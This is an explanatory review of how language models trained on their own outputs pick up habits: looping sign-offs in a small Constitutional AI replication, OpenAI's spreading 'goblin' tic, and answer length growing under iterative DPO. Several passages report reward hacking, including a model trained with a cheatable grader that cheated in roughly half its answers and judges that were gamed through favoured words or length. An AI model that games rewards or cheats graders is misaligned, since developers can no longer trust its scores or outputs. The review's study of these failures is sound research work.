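The one rewrite that Koh and colleagues print in full is shorter than its source, reducing three sentences on the half-life of carbon-14 to one. The rewrites of 2024 may have been long because the prompt was different. Yang and colleagues asked the model for its own response, which leaves room for its usual introductions and summaries, while Koh and colleagues asked it to reword the existing response.

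## Constitutional AI on a small model: polite closings repeated without end

Constitutional AI also trains a model on its own rewrites, but the model rewrites its own first answer to change what it says. The AI company Anthropic introduced the method in 2022 to make models less harmful with very little human labelling. When Xue Zhang of Stanford repeated the method on a much smaller model, some of the final model's answers ended by repeating thanks and good wishes in a loop.

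### Critique, revise, train

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, started with a 52-billion-parameter model trained only to be helpful and gave it questions meant to draw out harmful answers. In one example, a user wants to hack into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. The researchers then instruct the model to point out what is harmful in its answer, and it replies that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal. Next they instruct it to rewrite the answer without the harmful content, and the new version advises against hacking. They used 16 such pairs of critique and revision instructions, called principles, which together form the "constitution". Every question went through four rounds of critique and revision, each with a principle drawn at random.

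The model writes the revised answer with its first answer and the critique in context, but the training example pairs the revision with the question alone. Hugging Face's *Constitutional AI with Open LLMs* (2024), a later replication, warns that revisions can therefore begin with phrases such as "sure, here is a revised response" or "based on the messages above", much like the leaked phrases in on-policy SDFT. The replication addressed this by adding a few worked examples to the prompt.

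Bai and colleagues fine-tuned a fresh pretrained model on all four revisions for each of about 183,000 questions. To keep the model useful, they added two ordinary helpful answers to each of about 135,000 other prompts. These helpful answers made up roughly 27% of the training answers.

In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each harmful question, and another model picks the less harmful one according to a principle. These choices, together with human judgements of helpfulness, train a preference model to score answers. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring answers more likely.

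### Where the original boilerplate came from

Bai and colleagues also reported stock phrases in 2022, but in the second stage, reinforcement learning. Overtrained models could add boilerplate such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their answers to hostile prompts. Asked whether white people are superior to other races, one model firmly rejects the idea, then assures the user of their own worth and offers to listen. Bai and colleagues call this Goodharting, which means raising a score in ways that no longer serve the goal behind it. They report no such boilerplate from the revision stage, but they give no counts for either stage.

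The likely cause is selection. If reassuring answers tend to win harmlessness comparisons, the preference model will score reassurance highly even where it is out of place.

Bai and colleagues therefore changed the judging. They reworded some principles to discourage overreaction and used all 16 when labelling pairs. They also softened the labels, so that if the judge model gave its choice a probability of 60%, the label was 60% rather than 100%. When the model wrote out its reasoning first, its probabilities were almost always close to 0% or 100%, so they limited them to between 40% and 60%. They assessed these changes mainly by reading samples.

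### Zhang's replication

Zhang (2025), in *Constitution or Collapse?*, used Llama 3-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters. Zhang first trained it to follow instructions on a public dataset of GPT-4 answers, then had it answer harmful questions from Anthropic and critique and revise its answers. This produced 11,000 conversations, of which 10,000 were used for supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and the rest for a test set. The fine-tuned model then answered harmful questions twice each, and GPT-4o, a stronger model from OpenAI, chose the less harmful answer. Zhang used about 5,000 of these pairs for direct preference optimization (DPO), which replaced the preference model and reinforcement learning of the original Constitutional AI method.

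The model did become safer. On a set of harmful requests called HEx-PHI, the attack success rate fell from 71% to 42%. But its score on MT-Bench, in which a stronger model grades answers to 80 two-part conversations out of 10, fell from 6.05 to 5.46. Most of that loss came in the second part of the conversations, where the score fell from 5.28 to 4.28, while the score for the first part fell only from 6.84 to 6.63. Loops could explain the difference, because the first answer stays in the prompt when the model writes the second, but Zhang did not test this. The starting scores were measured before either stage, so we can't tell from them which stage caused the loss.

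In the published example of a loop, the model invites further questions, thanks the user for using the chatbot, wishes them a great day with a smiley, and then starts again. The wording varies slightly, with "inquiries" replacing "questions" in one repetition. Zhang calls this model collapse, although the loop occurs within single answers rather than over many rounds of training. Zhang doesn't report what share of answers looped.

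### From repeated emojis to repeated sentences

Zhang found repeated emojis in many of the final revisions in the training data. The proposed explanation is that SFT on these revisions taught the model to follow one emoji with another, and that the model then extended the pattern to whole sentences at the end of its answers. When Koh and colleagues had small models rewrite answers, the models also spoiled many correct ones, so an 8-billion-parameter model could plausibly write noisy revisions.

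A small change in the model's tendency to repeat itself can have a large effect. Suppose that after each closing line the model writes another with probability q and otherwise stops. The expected number of extra closings is then q/(1 − q):

| Probability of another closing | Expected extra closings |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 99% | 99 |

A real loop can be worse than this, because every copy gives the model more repeated text to continue.

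There is good evidence for the general claim that repetitive training text produces repetitive output. Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, measured it with rep-n, the share of word sequences of length n that repeat earlier ones:

rep-n = 1 − (number of different n-word sequences) / (total number of n-word sequences)

For example, "Have a great day" written three times in a row has 11 two-word sequences, but only four different ones, so its rep-2 is 1 − 4/11, or 64%. The researchers sorted text by rep-2 and trained a separate GPT-2 model on each portion. Models trained on more repetitive text wrote more repetitive text, often amplifying the repetition more than tenfold. Repetition also fell when the researchers hid some of the repeated words from the model's attention during training, which is evidence that repetition in the training text causes repetition in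 the output.

They found a similar pattern in fine-tuning. Llama2-7B had a rep-2 of 48% beforehand, 15% after training on instruction data with a rep-2 of 5.5%, and 54% after training on Wikipedia-based data with a rep-2 of 10.3%. But these experiments didn't test the least certain step in Zhang's account, that repetition of one kind, such as emojis, leads to repetition of another, such as polite sentences.

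Other fine-tuned models have fallen into loops. In *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026), one model repeated a sentence pattern up to the length limit on all 27 synthetic test inputs, which the paper attributes to overfitting to the output format. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026), one SFT run on a model's own outputs ended with the model producing strings of emojis.

Zhang bases this explanation on inspecting the data. Running an ablation would have meant training a second model on the same revisions without the emojis and comparing the two models.

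### Did DPO cause the loops?

Zhang reports loops in the final model, after DPO, and doesn't say whether the model looped after SFT alone, so DPO rather than SFT could plausibly be the cause. In *TD-DPO*, Lai, Lai and colleagues (2026) used DPO on 912 preference pairs to train a model to stop affirming mistakes in conversations with autistic children. The model's answers averaged 9.5 tokens after SFT and 17.8 after DPO, and the rate of repeated four-token sequences rose from 0.98% to 4.13%.

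Lai and colleagues also found that DPO substantially lowered the probability that the model would stop where a reference answer ended, which means a higher q in the example above. They link the problem to changes in tokens that the preferred and rejected answers share. Their modified version of DPO gives less weight to the shared tokens in rejected answers, and it reduced repetition to only 0.33%.

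DPO can also remove loops. *Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production* (2025) used it on three kinds of looping output and cut their repetition rates from 13–60% to 0–2%. Whether DPO removes or reinforces loops depends on the preference pairs. In Zhang's data, GPT-4o chose the less harmful answer, and a string of good wishes is harmless. If looping answers won more than half of their comparisons with non-looping ones, DPO would have favoured loops. Counting the loops among the chosen and rejected answers would be an easy way to check.

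The training text may not be the whole explanation either. In *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, Vera Zúñiga (2026) had models generate text by always choosing the most likely next token, given only the last two tokens. From 96 random starts, Pythia-160m got stuck repeating one token 43% of the time and GPT-Neo-125m 5% of the time, although both learned from the same collection of text. The test is narrow and uses no prompt, and the models differ in other ways, but it shows that similar size and the same training text don't guarantee the same tendency to loop.

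### Is size the problem?

Zhang suggests that the original 52-billion-parameter model avoided loops because of its size. But the two studies also used different training data. Bai and colleagues mixed in many ordinary helpful answers, while Zhang describes SFT on revised answers to harmful questions only. Size also doesn't fully prevent repetition. *Repetition In Repetition Out* found that repetition fell as models grew to 6.7 billion parameters, but that a 66-billion-parameter model still repeated itself heavily.

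Two other replications used models about the same size as Zhang's and reported no loops. Hugging Face generated revisions with Mistral-7B-Instruct, then trained a Mistral-7B base model on them and a large set of helpful conversations. *Contextual Constitutional AI*, a small course project, trained a newer version of Mistral-7B-Instruct on 3,000 revised answers and 800 helpful conversations.

| | Zhang | Hugging Face | *Contextual Constitutional AI* |
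|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 3-8B | Mistral-7B | Mistral-7B |
| Helpful answers mixed into SFT | None described | Large chat dataset | 800 |
| The two answers in a preference pair | Two samples, ranked by GPT-4o | First answer and its revision | First answer and its revision |
| MT-Bench without revision training | 6.05 | About 6.25 | 6.62 |
| MT-Bench with revision training | 5.46 after DPO | About 6.38 after SFT | 5.58 after SFT, 6.01 after DPO |
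| Loops reported | Yes | No | No |

The course project's figures are for the version that chose principles at random, as Bai and colleagues did. In that version, DPO recovered part of what was lost in SFT. Hugging Face's scores varied more after DPO but did not clearly fall. Neither project measured repetition, so a few loops could have gone unnoticed, but neither result suggests that a model of this size must fail.

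The model family could matter too. Chacón Menke (2025) tested self-critique on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and found that it reduced harm more in the Llama-based ones than in the others.

### Cleaning the text with a stronger model

Zhang's first paper proposed having a stronger model clean the revisions before training. The follow-up, *Collapse-Resistant Constitutional AI for Small Language Models through Synthetic Revision Filtering* (2026), uses GPT-4o-mini to do this. GPT-4o-mini keeps only one copy of each repeated sentence or closing and removes piles of sign-offs, emojis and stray foreign characters. It also deletes an unfinished last sentence and repairs the punctuation.

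The prompt also forbids the cleaner to continue the conversation or add facts or caveats. The cleaner must keep refusals just as strong and return text that is already clean unchanged. The rule about refusals matters because softening them would undo the safety training. Zhang doesn't report how often GPT-4o-mini broke these rules.

GPT-4o-mini cleans the revisions before SFT. The fine-tuned model may still write some loops, so GPT-4o-mini also cleans both answers in every preference pair before GPT-4o compares them. This stops the judge from rewarding a loop, but it also means that no rejected answer in the DPO data contains one, so DPO can't directly teach the model to avoid loops.

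To measure loops, Zhang prepared rep-n for sequences of two, three and four words, along with distinct-n, a measure of variety that falls as repetition rises. A third measure, the tail-loop rate, is the share of answers that end in a sentence or four-word sequence used earlier in the same answer. It detects repeated endings that barely affect rep-n. If the only repetition in a 200-word answer is a second "Have a great day" at the end, its rep-4 is only about 0.5%, but the answer counts fully towards the tail-loop rate. The measure can also flag a good answer that happens to end on a four-word phrase it used before.

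Zhang has not yet run these measures, MT-Bench or the test of attack success on the trained models, so the evidence so far comes from the training curves. During SFT, the loss fell smoothly from 2.06 to 1.73. During DPO, the share of pairs in which training favoured the chosen answer over the rejected one rose from 32% to 68%. Entropy, which measures how unpredictable the model's next token is, fell only slightly, from 1.20 to 1.14.

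The curves show that the model could learn from the cleaned data without training becoming unstable, but they don't show that the loops are gone. Training computes the probability of existing text, while a loop develops when the model writes freely and each repeated sentence becomes part of the prompt for the next. Zhang also compares the new DPO curves to the healthy part of the 2025 curves, so a model can evidently go through a healthy stretch of training and still end up looping.

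Even a low tail-loop rate would not show that cleaning was responsible, because the follow-up also trained on 9,844 preference pairs, almost twice as many as before. Zhang had planned to compare the method with no filter, a rule-based filter and a combination of the two, but has built only the version with GPT-4o-mini. The most useful comparison would be to train one model on raw text and another on cleaned text under the same settings, and measure loops after SFT and again after DPO. That would test both the emoji explanation and the suspicion about DPO.

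### Using loops as bad examples

A developer can also find loops with simple rules and train the model against them. Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026) did this in *One Byte, One Token* with a 27-billion-parameter model they had converted to read and write single bytes. They sampled 61,600 answers from the model and marked an answer as bad if it hit the length limit, had a high rate of repeated eight-token sequences or repeated whole sentences. They then used DPO to train the model to prefer clean answers over looping ones.

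The share of bad answers fell from 11.9% to 7.7%, but accuracy on 300 arithmetic problems dropped from 97.7% to 80.7%, and the average output tripled in length. Running SFT on short, correct answers before DPO brought accuracy back up to 92.7%.

A third round cut bad answers to 0.2%, mostly because the model had almost stopped reasoning. Of the 252 answers that included reasoning, 211 had fewer than 60 characters of it. The researchers traced this to choosing the shortest answer as the preferred one, which favoured answers with no reasoning. They changed the rule so that both answers in a pair have similar lengths and the preferred one contains at least a quarter as much reasoning as the rejected one.

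## OpenAI's goblins: a rewarded verbal habit that re-entered the training data

After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. The company started checking it for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked for both words to be included. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" had risen 52%. The model was using both words in metaphors.

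A rise of 175% means the model mentioned goblins 2.75 times as often as before, but OpenAI doesn't give the starting rate. It could have gone from 4 mentions per 100,000 answers to 11, or from 400 to 1,100. The company did not find the numbers alarming at the time.

Mentions of goblins increased more with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI traced most of them to one personality. ChatGPT let users pick a personality, each with its own system prompt (instructions the model reads before the conversation). The prompt for the Nerdy personality described the model as "an unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor to a human". Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", a rate per response about 78 times that of the rest of ChatGPT.

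OpenAI took this as evidence against a general internet trend as the cause, since a trend should have shown up more evenly. This evidence alone doesn't show that training was responsible, because a playful prompt could produce playful words without it.

### Auditing the reward

OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to teach its models to follow the personality prompts, and one reward signal was meant to encourage the Nerdy style. To audit the rewards, the company compared training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. Comparing within a task matters because answers to a question about fantasy games will mention goblins more often whatever the reward is. The Nerdy reward stood out because it scored the outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets audited.

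OpenAI doesn't say how many datasets it compared or how large the difference in score was. The comparison also doesn't show whether the reward favoured the word "goblin" itself or a playfulness that tended to come with it. Replacing "goblin" with a duller word in otherwise identical answers and scoring them again would have settled this. The distinction hardly matters for the word's spread, because rewarding playfulness would also reinforce the words that tend to come with it. It matters more for the repair, because a reward for whimsy can also reinforce mentions of other creatures. OpenAI later found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become tics too.

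*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that a judge model's bias toward certain words can cause this kind of growth. The researchers added such a bias to a judge and trained other models on its scores. On both datasets, the biased score kept rising while an unbiased score levelled off or fell. Some of the affected models lost very little on general tests such as Arena-Hard, which fits OpenAI's experience that no failing evaluation pointed to the goblins.

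Reward models can also learn to favour particular words without anyone intending it. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter model to write stories, using a reward model fitted to human preferences. After 200 training steps, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. In a second experiment, on counselling conversations, the share of replies that opened with "Okay" rose from almost zero to about 60%.

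Their remedy is an audit that runs during training. Every five steps, a language model reads 32 recent answers with their scores, looks for patterns that the reward seems to favour, and may write one new penalty. A smaller model then checks every answer against the list of penalties and takes half a point off the reward for each match. "Okay" spread as before until the list included a penalty for that specific word. Late in training, the story-writing model trained with the penalties scored 60.8 on an outside writing test, compared with 56.0 for the one trained on the reward model alone.

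### How the habit got out of the Nerdy prompt

A third of goblin mentions appeared in responses that did not use the Nerdy personality, although OpenAI applied the reward only to responses that did. To see whether the habit was transferring, the company tracked mentions during training with and without the Nerdy prompt. Both rates rose by nearly the same proportion.

One would expect that pattern if training raised the word's score by about the same amount in every context. Suppose the model used "goblin" with a probability of 1% under the Nerdy prompt and 0.02% without it. Adding 1.6 to the word's score multiplies any small probability by about five, so the probabilities rise to roughly 5% and 0.1%. The model uses the same parameters with and without the Nerdy prompt, and the reward did not discourage the word in ordinary answers.

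Reinforcement learning can spread more serious habits in the same way. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on programming problems with a grader it could cheat. The training prompt told the model to act as an expert Python programmer. After training, it cheated in 49.8% of its answers under that prompt, 41.8% with no system prompt, and 53.6% under a prompt that told it not to cheat.

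In *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (2026), a model wrote small software tools, and those with helper functions tended to earn higher rewards. By the sixth training step, it was writing elaborate helpers even when this broke the tool by leaving no function with the name other software used to call it. The researchers could see the failure in the count of mismatched names but not in the overall reward.

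### The loop, and the part nobody has tested

Reinforcement learning alone is enough to explain the process so far, but OpenAI describes a second stage that makes it a case of self-training. Some of the playful answers that earn high rewards mention goblins, so the model mentions them more often as training goes on. Developers then reuse some of the model's answers as SFT data, and the model trained on them is even more likely to use the word. Any reinforcement learning that follows starts from a higher rate of goblin mentions.

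OpenAI measured the reward's preference for creature words and found that their use grew in parallel with and without the Nerdy prompt. It also searched GPT-5.5's SFT data and found "many datapoints" containing "goblin" or "gremlin", but didn't say how many or how that compares with ordinary text. It is reasonable to infer that these data strengthened the habit, but the size of the effect is unknown. GPT-5.5's training began before OpenAI understood the problem, so it may also have included the Nerdy reward, but the company doesn't say whether it did.

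No published experiment isolates the SFT step's contribution. Doing so would require training two copies of the same model, one on the reused answers unchanged and the other on the same set without the mentions of creatures, with everything else held equal.

The closest thing available is another experiment by Zhao, Wu and colleagues, who deliberately created a goblin habit. They had Qwen3-4B answer about 10,000 varied questions under a system prompt that combined the first sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt with an instruction to always include "Goblin", and kept only the answers that contained the word. They then trained models on these answers under various other system prompts. When the model being trained was Qwen3-4B itself, this was offline self-distillation with a filter.

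The spread depended heavily on the prompt used in training:

| Training | Goblins under the training prompt | Goblins under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, "You are a helpful assistant" | 56.0% | 39.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, "You are a helpful assistant" | 60.1% | 50.5% |
| Average over three prompts, trained separately | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| The same three, after earlier goblin training with no system prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |

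When the training prompt was the Nerdy sentence alone, the habit was mostly confined to that prompt, where its rate was 61.9 percentage points higher than under the others. The researchers attribute this to a default persona that influences a model's answers under every prompt. They think a habit spreads widely when training changes that persona, but not when the training prompt evokes a very different character. Across 60 fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-4B, they compared the model's internal activity under each training prompt with its activity under no system prompt. The more the two differed before training, the more the habit was confined to its training prompt (an average correlation of 0.72).

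So in OpenAI's loop, it matters which prompt accompanied the reused answers. If goblin answers were stored with the Nerdy prompt, they might have done little harm elsewhere at first. If they were stored with a generic prompt or none, they would probably have spread the word widely, and the last row of the table suggests that later Nerdy training would then have spread it too. OpenAI doesn't say how it stored them. The experiment used small models and put a goblin in every training answer, so its percentages are a poor guide to a dataset where the word is rare.

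### Why GPT-5.5 still had goblins

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned goblins less often. For later training, OpenAI removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered training data containing creature words.

These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which was already in training when OpenAI found the cause. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it used the creature words more than GPT-5.4 did, even when OpenAI left Nerdy responses out of the comparison. By then the habit was evidently part of how the model ordinarily wrote, so switching off a personality could no longer remove it.

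Employees noticed the habit as soon as they tested GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The company added an instruction to Codex's prompt not to mention goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us* reports that the instruction appeared twice in the prompt. The public found it on GitHub before OpenAI had given any explanation. Such an instruction does not change the model's parameters. OpenAI also published a command for Codex users who want the goblins back.

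There is little independent evidence. Arena, a site that collects people's comparisons of AI models, plotted creature words in GPT models over time and confirmed the trend, noting that its own copy of GPT-5.5 ran without the anti-goblin instruction. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, the forum post that quotes Arena, also describes a test in which five GPT models were each asked ten times what they would like to discuss about fantasy and adventure. The 50 answers contained two goblins, neither from GPT-5.5. The post, which appeared shortly before OpenAI's explanation, took these results as evidence against a training artefact.

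The test was too small to find a rare habit. If a model mentions goblins in 1% of its answers, ten answers will contain none about 90% of the time. The questions were also short and mostly asked about goblins or words beginning with "g", while the complaint was about metaphors in answers on other subjects. OpenAI does not appear to have published figures for models trained after the filtering, so it is not known how well its repairs worked.

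### Which words a filter can remove

"Goblin" is close to an ideal target for a word filter. Suppose that out of a million training answers, 2,000 contain a stray goblin and another 100 mention goblins because the user asked about folklore or a fantasy game. Deleting all 2,100 removes about 0.2% of the data, and 95% of the deleted answers contained a stray goblin. Losing the 100 good answers matters little, though a developer might want to keep them so that the model can still discuss goblins when asked.

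OpenAI's search turned up the word "frog", but most uses of it were legitimate, so a filter on that word would mainly have removed good answers.

Common phrases are even harder to filter, because each use may be reasonable. Baldo and colleagues point out that starting a reply with "Okay" is harmful only when most replies do it. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) defines a tic as a recurrent expression "only weakly tied to local communicative need", and suggests checking whether a word is overrepresented compared with text of the same genre. A filter that looks at one answer at a time can't make that comparison.

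A developer could instead discard answers containing the phrase until it appears at a normal rate, but this can remove much of the data. If 60% of answers open with "Okay" and people in similar conversations do so 10% of the time, the developer has to discard about 93% of the "Okay" answers, or 56% of the whole dataset. Deleting only the word loses much less data, and for longer phrases a stronger model can do the editing, as in Zhang's cleaning of polite closings. The developer could also penalize the phrase in the reward, which addresses the cause.

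Filters also miss any word that is not on their list. A search for goblins would have left the raccoons and pigeons in place. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a harder case, in which a model acquired a judge's preference between two animals from the scores the judge gave its answers to number or syllable exercises. Deleting animal names from those answers would not obviously have helped. The researchers instead scored each answer with two judges that had different preferences, then removed the part of the reward on which the judges disagreed. That part made up only a few per cent of the reward's variance, but removing it stopped the model from acquiring the preference in both settings they tested.

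In their goblin experiment, Zhao, Wu and colleagues found a remedy that needs no word list. Before training, they sampled ordinary answers from the model with no system prompt and mixed these into the goblin data. For Qwen3-4B trained as a "helpful assistant", the goblin rate under other prompts fell from 39.4% to 4.0%, while the rate under the training prompt rose slightly, from 56.0% to 62.7%. A penalty on the KL divergence from the original model's ordinary answers worked about as well. Here the model's own text limited the habit's spread because the researchers collected it before the habit existed. Ordinary answers sampled from GPT-5.5 would already have contained some goblins.

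## Preference training on a model's own answers and the growth of length

A judge with even a slight preference for longer answers can apply it in almost every comparison, because two answers usually differ in length. The reward behind OpenAI's goblins, by contrast, favoured a word that most answers lack. When a model repeatedly writes answers, ranks them and trains on the ranking, its answers can more than double in length within a few rounds.

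### One round of the loop

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had one model both write answers and rank them. They used supervised fine-tuning to teach Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 to answer questions, using 3,200 human-written examples, and to grade answers, using another 1,630.

For each new prompt, the model writes four answers at temperature 0.7. The same model grades each answer out of 5 three times, and the answer's score is the average of those grades. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers form a preference pair, unless their scores tie. DPO then trains the model on these pairs, and the new model writes and grades the answers for the next round.

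Grading can favor longer answers. Under the grading instructions, an answer earns a fourth point if it addresses the question "directly and comprehensively", even if it could be a little more concise. Only the fifth point requires it to contain no extraneous information. A padded but complete answer can therefore get 4, while a brief one that covers only the basics may get 3.

A mild preference for longer answers compounds over rounds of training. Suppose the lengths of a model's answers follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 40% of the average, and a judge picks the longer of two answers 70% of the time. The chosen answers are then about 9% longer than average. If each new model reproduced the chosen answers exactly, and the spread grew in proportion to the average, answers would be 54% longer after five rounds.

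DPO can lengthen answers faster than this because it widens the gap in probability between winners and losers rather than just copying the winners. Little in the method keeps the model's answers at the winners' length. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier finding that DPO-trained models write answers almost twice as long as those in their training data.

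### Where length enters the DPO loss

For a prompt x, a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l, the DPO loss is:

L(θ) = − log σ(Δ)

Δ = β log [πθ(y_w | x) / πref(y_w | x)] − β log [πθ(y_l | x) / πref(y_l | x)]

Here πθ is the model in training, πref is the frozen reference model, and β is a constant, often 0.1. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Each of the two terms in Δ is an answer's implicit reward, which is positive if training has made the answer more likely than under the reference model. Training lowers the loss by raising the margin Δ.

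The probability of an answer is a product of token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per token:

log [πθ(y | x) / πref(y | x)] = Σₜ log [πθ(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) / πref(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)]

A longer answer has more terms. Suppose the terms average 0.02 in the preferred answer and 0.01 in the rejected one. Before multiplying by β, the margins are:

| Preferred and rejected lengths | Sum over all tokens | Sum over 200 tokens from each | Average per token |
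|---|---|---|---|
| 400 and 200 tokens | 8 − 2 = 6 | 4 − 2 = 2 | 0.01 |
| 200 and 400 tokens | 4 − 4 = 0 | 4 − 2 = 2 | 0.01 |

Token for token, the preferred answer is ahead by the same amount in both rows, but ordinary DPO gives the first pair a margin of 6 and the second a margin of zero. Lu and colleagues argue that pairs with inflated margins then contribute more to training, so DPO learns more from long winners than from short ones. The gradient only partly supports this:

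∇L = −β σ(−Δ) [∇ log πθ(y_w | x) − ∇ log πθ(y_l | x)]

The sum in the bracket has more terms for longer answers, but its weight, σ(−Δ), shrinks as the margin grows, so a pair with an inflated margin soon counts for less.

Preference training also changes where the model stops. If the rejected answer is 200 tokens long and the preferred answer is 400, training makes the rejected answer's ending less likely and the tokens that continue the preferred answer past the 200th more likely. When the longer answer is preferred in most pairs, these effects add up and the model learns to stop later.

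The same loss shortens answers when the judge prefers shorter ones, and it can shorten them far more than intended. In *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (2026), the judge preferred the shorter answer in 68% of the pairs on which its verdicts agreed. DPO on 240 pairs cut the median answer to 75 characters, although the prompt asked for about 300.

The loss may still exaggerate length more than other traits. *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) used a public collection of answer pairs with 30,847 human judgements. Annotators favoured longer answers and answers with Markdown formatting about equally, choosing each roughly 73% of the time when only one answer in a pair had the trait. One round of DPO made a small model's answers a third longer, but it raised the share of formatted answers by less than the variation between training runs. The two measures are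 hard to compare because an answer either has formatting or doesn't, while length has no ceiling.

### Rising win rates and longer answers

Yuan and colleagues tested each version of their model on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 judges the model's answers against those of GPT-4 Turbo. Iteration 1 is the model before any DPO.

| Iteration | Win rate | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.94% | 1,092 |
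| 2 | 15.38% | 1,552 |
| 3 | 20.44% | 2,552 |

The win rate doubled while answers became 2.3 times as long, and the second round of DPO added more length than the first. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that length may have contributed to the gains. They also judged the models' answers to 50 instructions without knowing which model wrote which, and their verdicts agreed with GPT-4's. This agreement makes it less likely that the gain came only from a bias specific to GPT-4, but people also tend to favour longer answers, as Ferrara and colleagues' data show.

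An iterative DPO experiment from June 2024, which used a separate reward model as the judge, had a more extreme result. By the third round, answers averaged about 5,600 characters, nearly three times the length of GPT-4's, and the length-controlled win rate was only 12%.

A raw win rate counts the judge's verdicts without adjusting for length. To get the length-controlled rate, AlpacaEval fits a regression that predicts the verdicts partly from the difference in length between the model's answers and the baseline's, then sets the length term to zero. The result estimates how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026) reports that this correction brought AlpacaEval's results closer to the rankings from people's votes on Chatbot Arena.

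The June 2024 model's length-controlled win rate of 12% corresponds to log-odds of about −2. If the roughly 3,600 extra characters added 1.5 to the log-odds of a win, the raw win rate would be about 38%. A developer who looked only at the raw rate would think the model won more than three times as often as it did at equal length.

Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, repeated the self-rewarding method on Mistral-7B-Instruct and reported both rates:

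| DPO rounds | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.1% | 23.5% | 1,549 |
| 1 | 26.1% | 26.7% | 1,916 |
| 2 | 27.2% | 24.8% | 2,446 |
| 3 | 28.4% | 24.0% | 2,871 |

The raw rate rose by 12 points, while the length-controlled rate ended half a point above where it started. The first round may have brought a real improvement, but the next two made answers nearly a thousand characters longer and lost most of that improvement. The original 70-billion-parameter model may have improved more, since a larger model may grade better.

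Answers grew much less when the starting model was weaker. Zhou and colleagues also ran the method on a Mistral-7B base model that they had fine-tuned themselves, and its answers went from 965 to 1,192 characters. As a judge, this model was right about 50% of the time on a standard test with two options, which is no better than chance, compared with about 60% for the Instruct model. A judge that chooses almost at random gives DPO little to amplify, although an inaccurate judge can still consistently favour longer answers.

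Answers grew more when they were ranked by the model's own implicit reward than by an external reward model. The implicit reward measures how much likelier DPO has made an answer, using the sum over tokens given above. With the fine-tuned Mistral-7B, answers averaged 1,390 characters after three rounds with the implicit reward, compared with 1,291 under an external reward model. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation*, found a wider gap after four rounds, 2,412 characters against 1,709, though their two runs also used different values of β. An implicit reward would be expected to favour length, because it inherits the preferences in the earlier training data and adds them up token by token.

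### Correcting the loss

One remedy, R-DPO, adds a length term to the margin:

L(θ) = − log σ(Δ + α(|y_w| − |y_l|))

Here |y| is an answer's length in tokens and α sets the strength of the correction. If the preferred answer is longer, the added term accounts for part of the preference, so the model learns less from the pair. For example, if α = 0.005 and the preferred answer is 200 tokens longer, the term is 1, which lowers the pair's weight at the start of training from 0.50 to 0.27. If the preferred answer is 200 tokens shorter, the weight rises to 0.73.

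BA-DPO, the method of Ferrara and colleagues, learns the size of the correction from the data as a single number, θ, which describes the annotators' bias and is separate from the model's parameters. The method adds θ to the margin when the preferred answer is long, subtracts θ when the rejected answer is long, and adds nothing otherwise. An answer counts as long if it has at least 1.5 times as many words as the other.

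SamPO, from Lu and colleagues, leaves the pairs' weights alone and changes the sum. It counts the tokens in the shorter answer, draws that many at random from each answer, and adds up only those:

Δ = β Σ_(t in S_w) log [πθ(y_w,t) / πref(y_w,t)] − β Σ_(t in S_l) log [πθ(y_l,t) / πref(y_l,t)]

S_w and S_l are the two samples, and each token's probability still depends on the prompt and all earlier tokens. Averaging over tokens would also equalise the lengths, but Lu and colleagues rejected it because it smooths away differences between tokens. They report less verbosity than with DPO and improvements of 5% to 12% on their benchmarks.

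Other developers average the log-probabilities of an answer's tokens instead of summing them. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a small language model, does this and uses β = 5 to make up for the smaller values. SimPO, which *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) presents as a direct answer to length bias, also uses the average.

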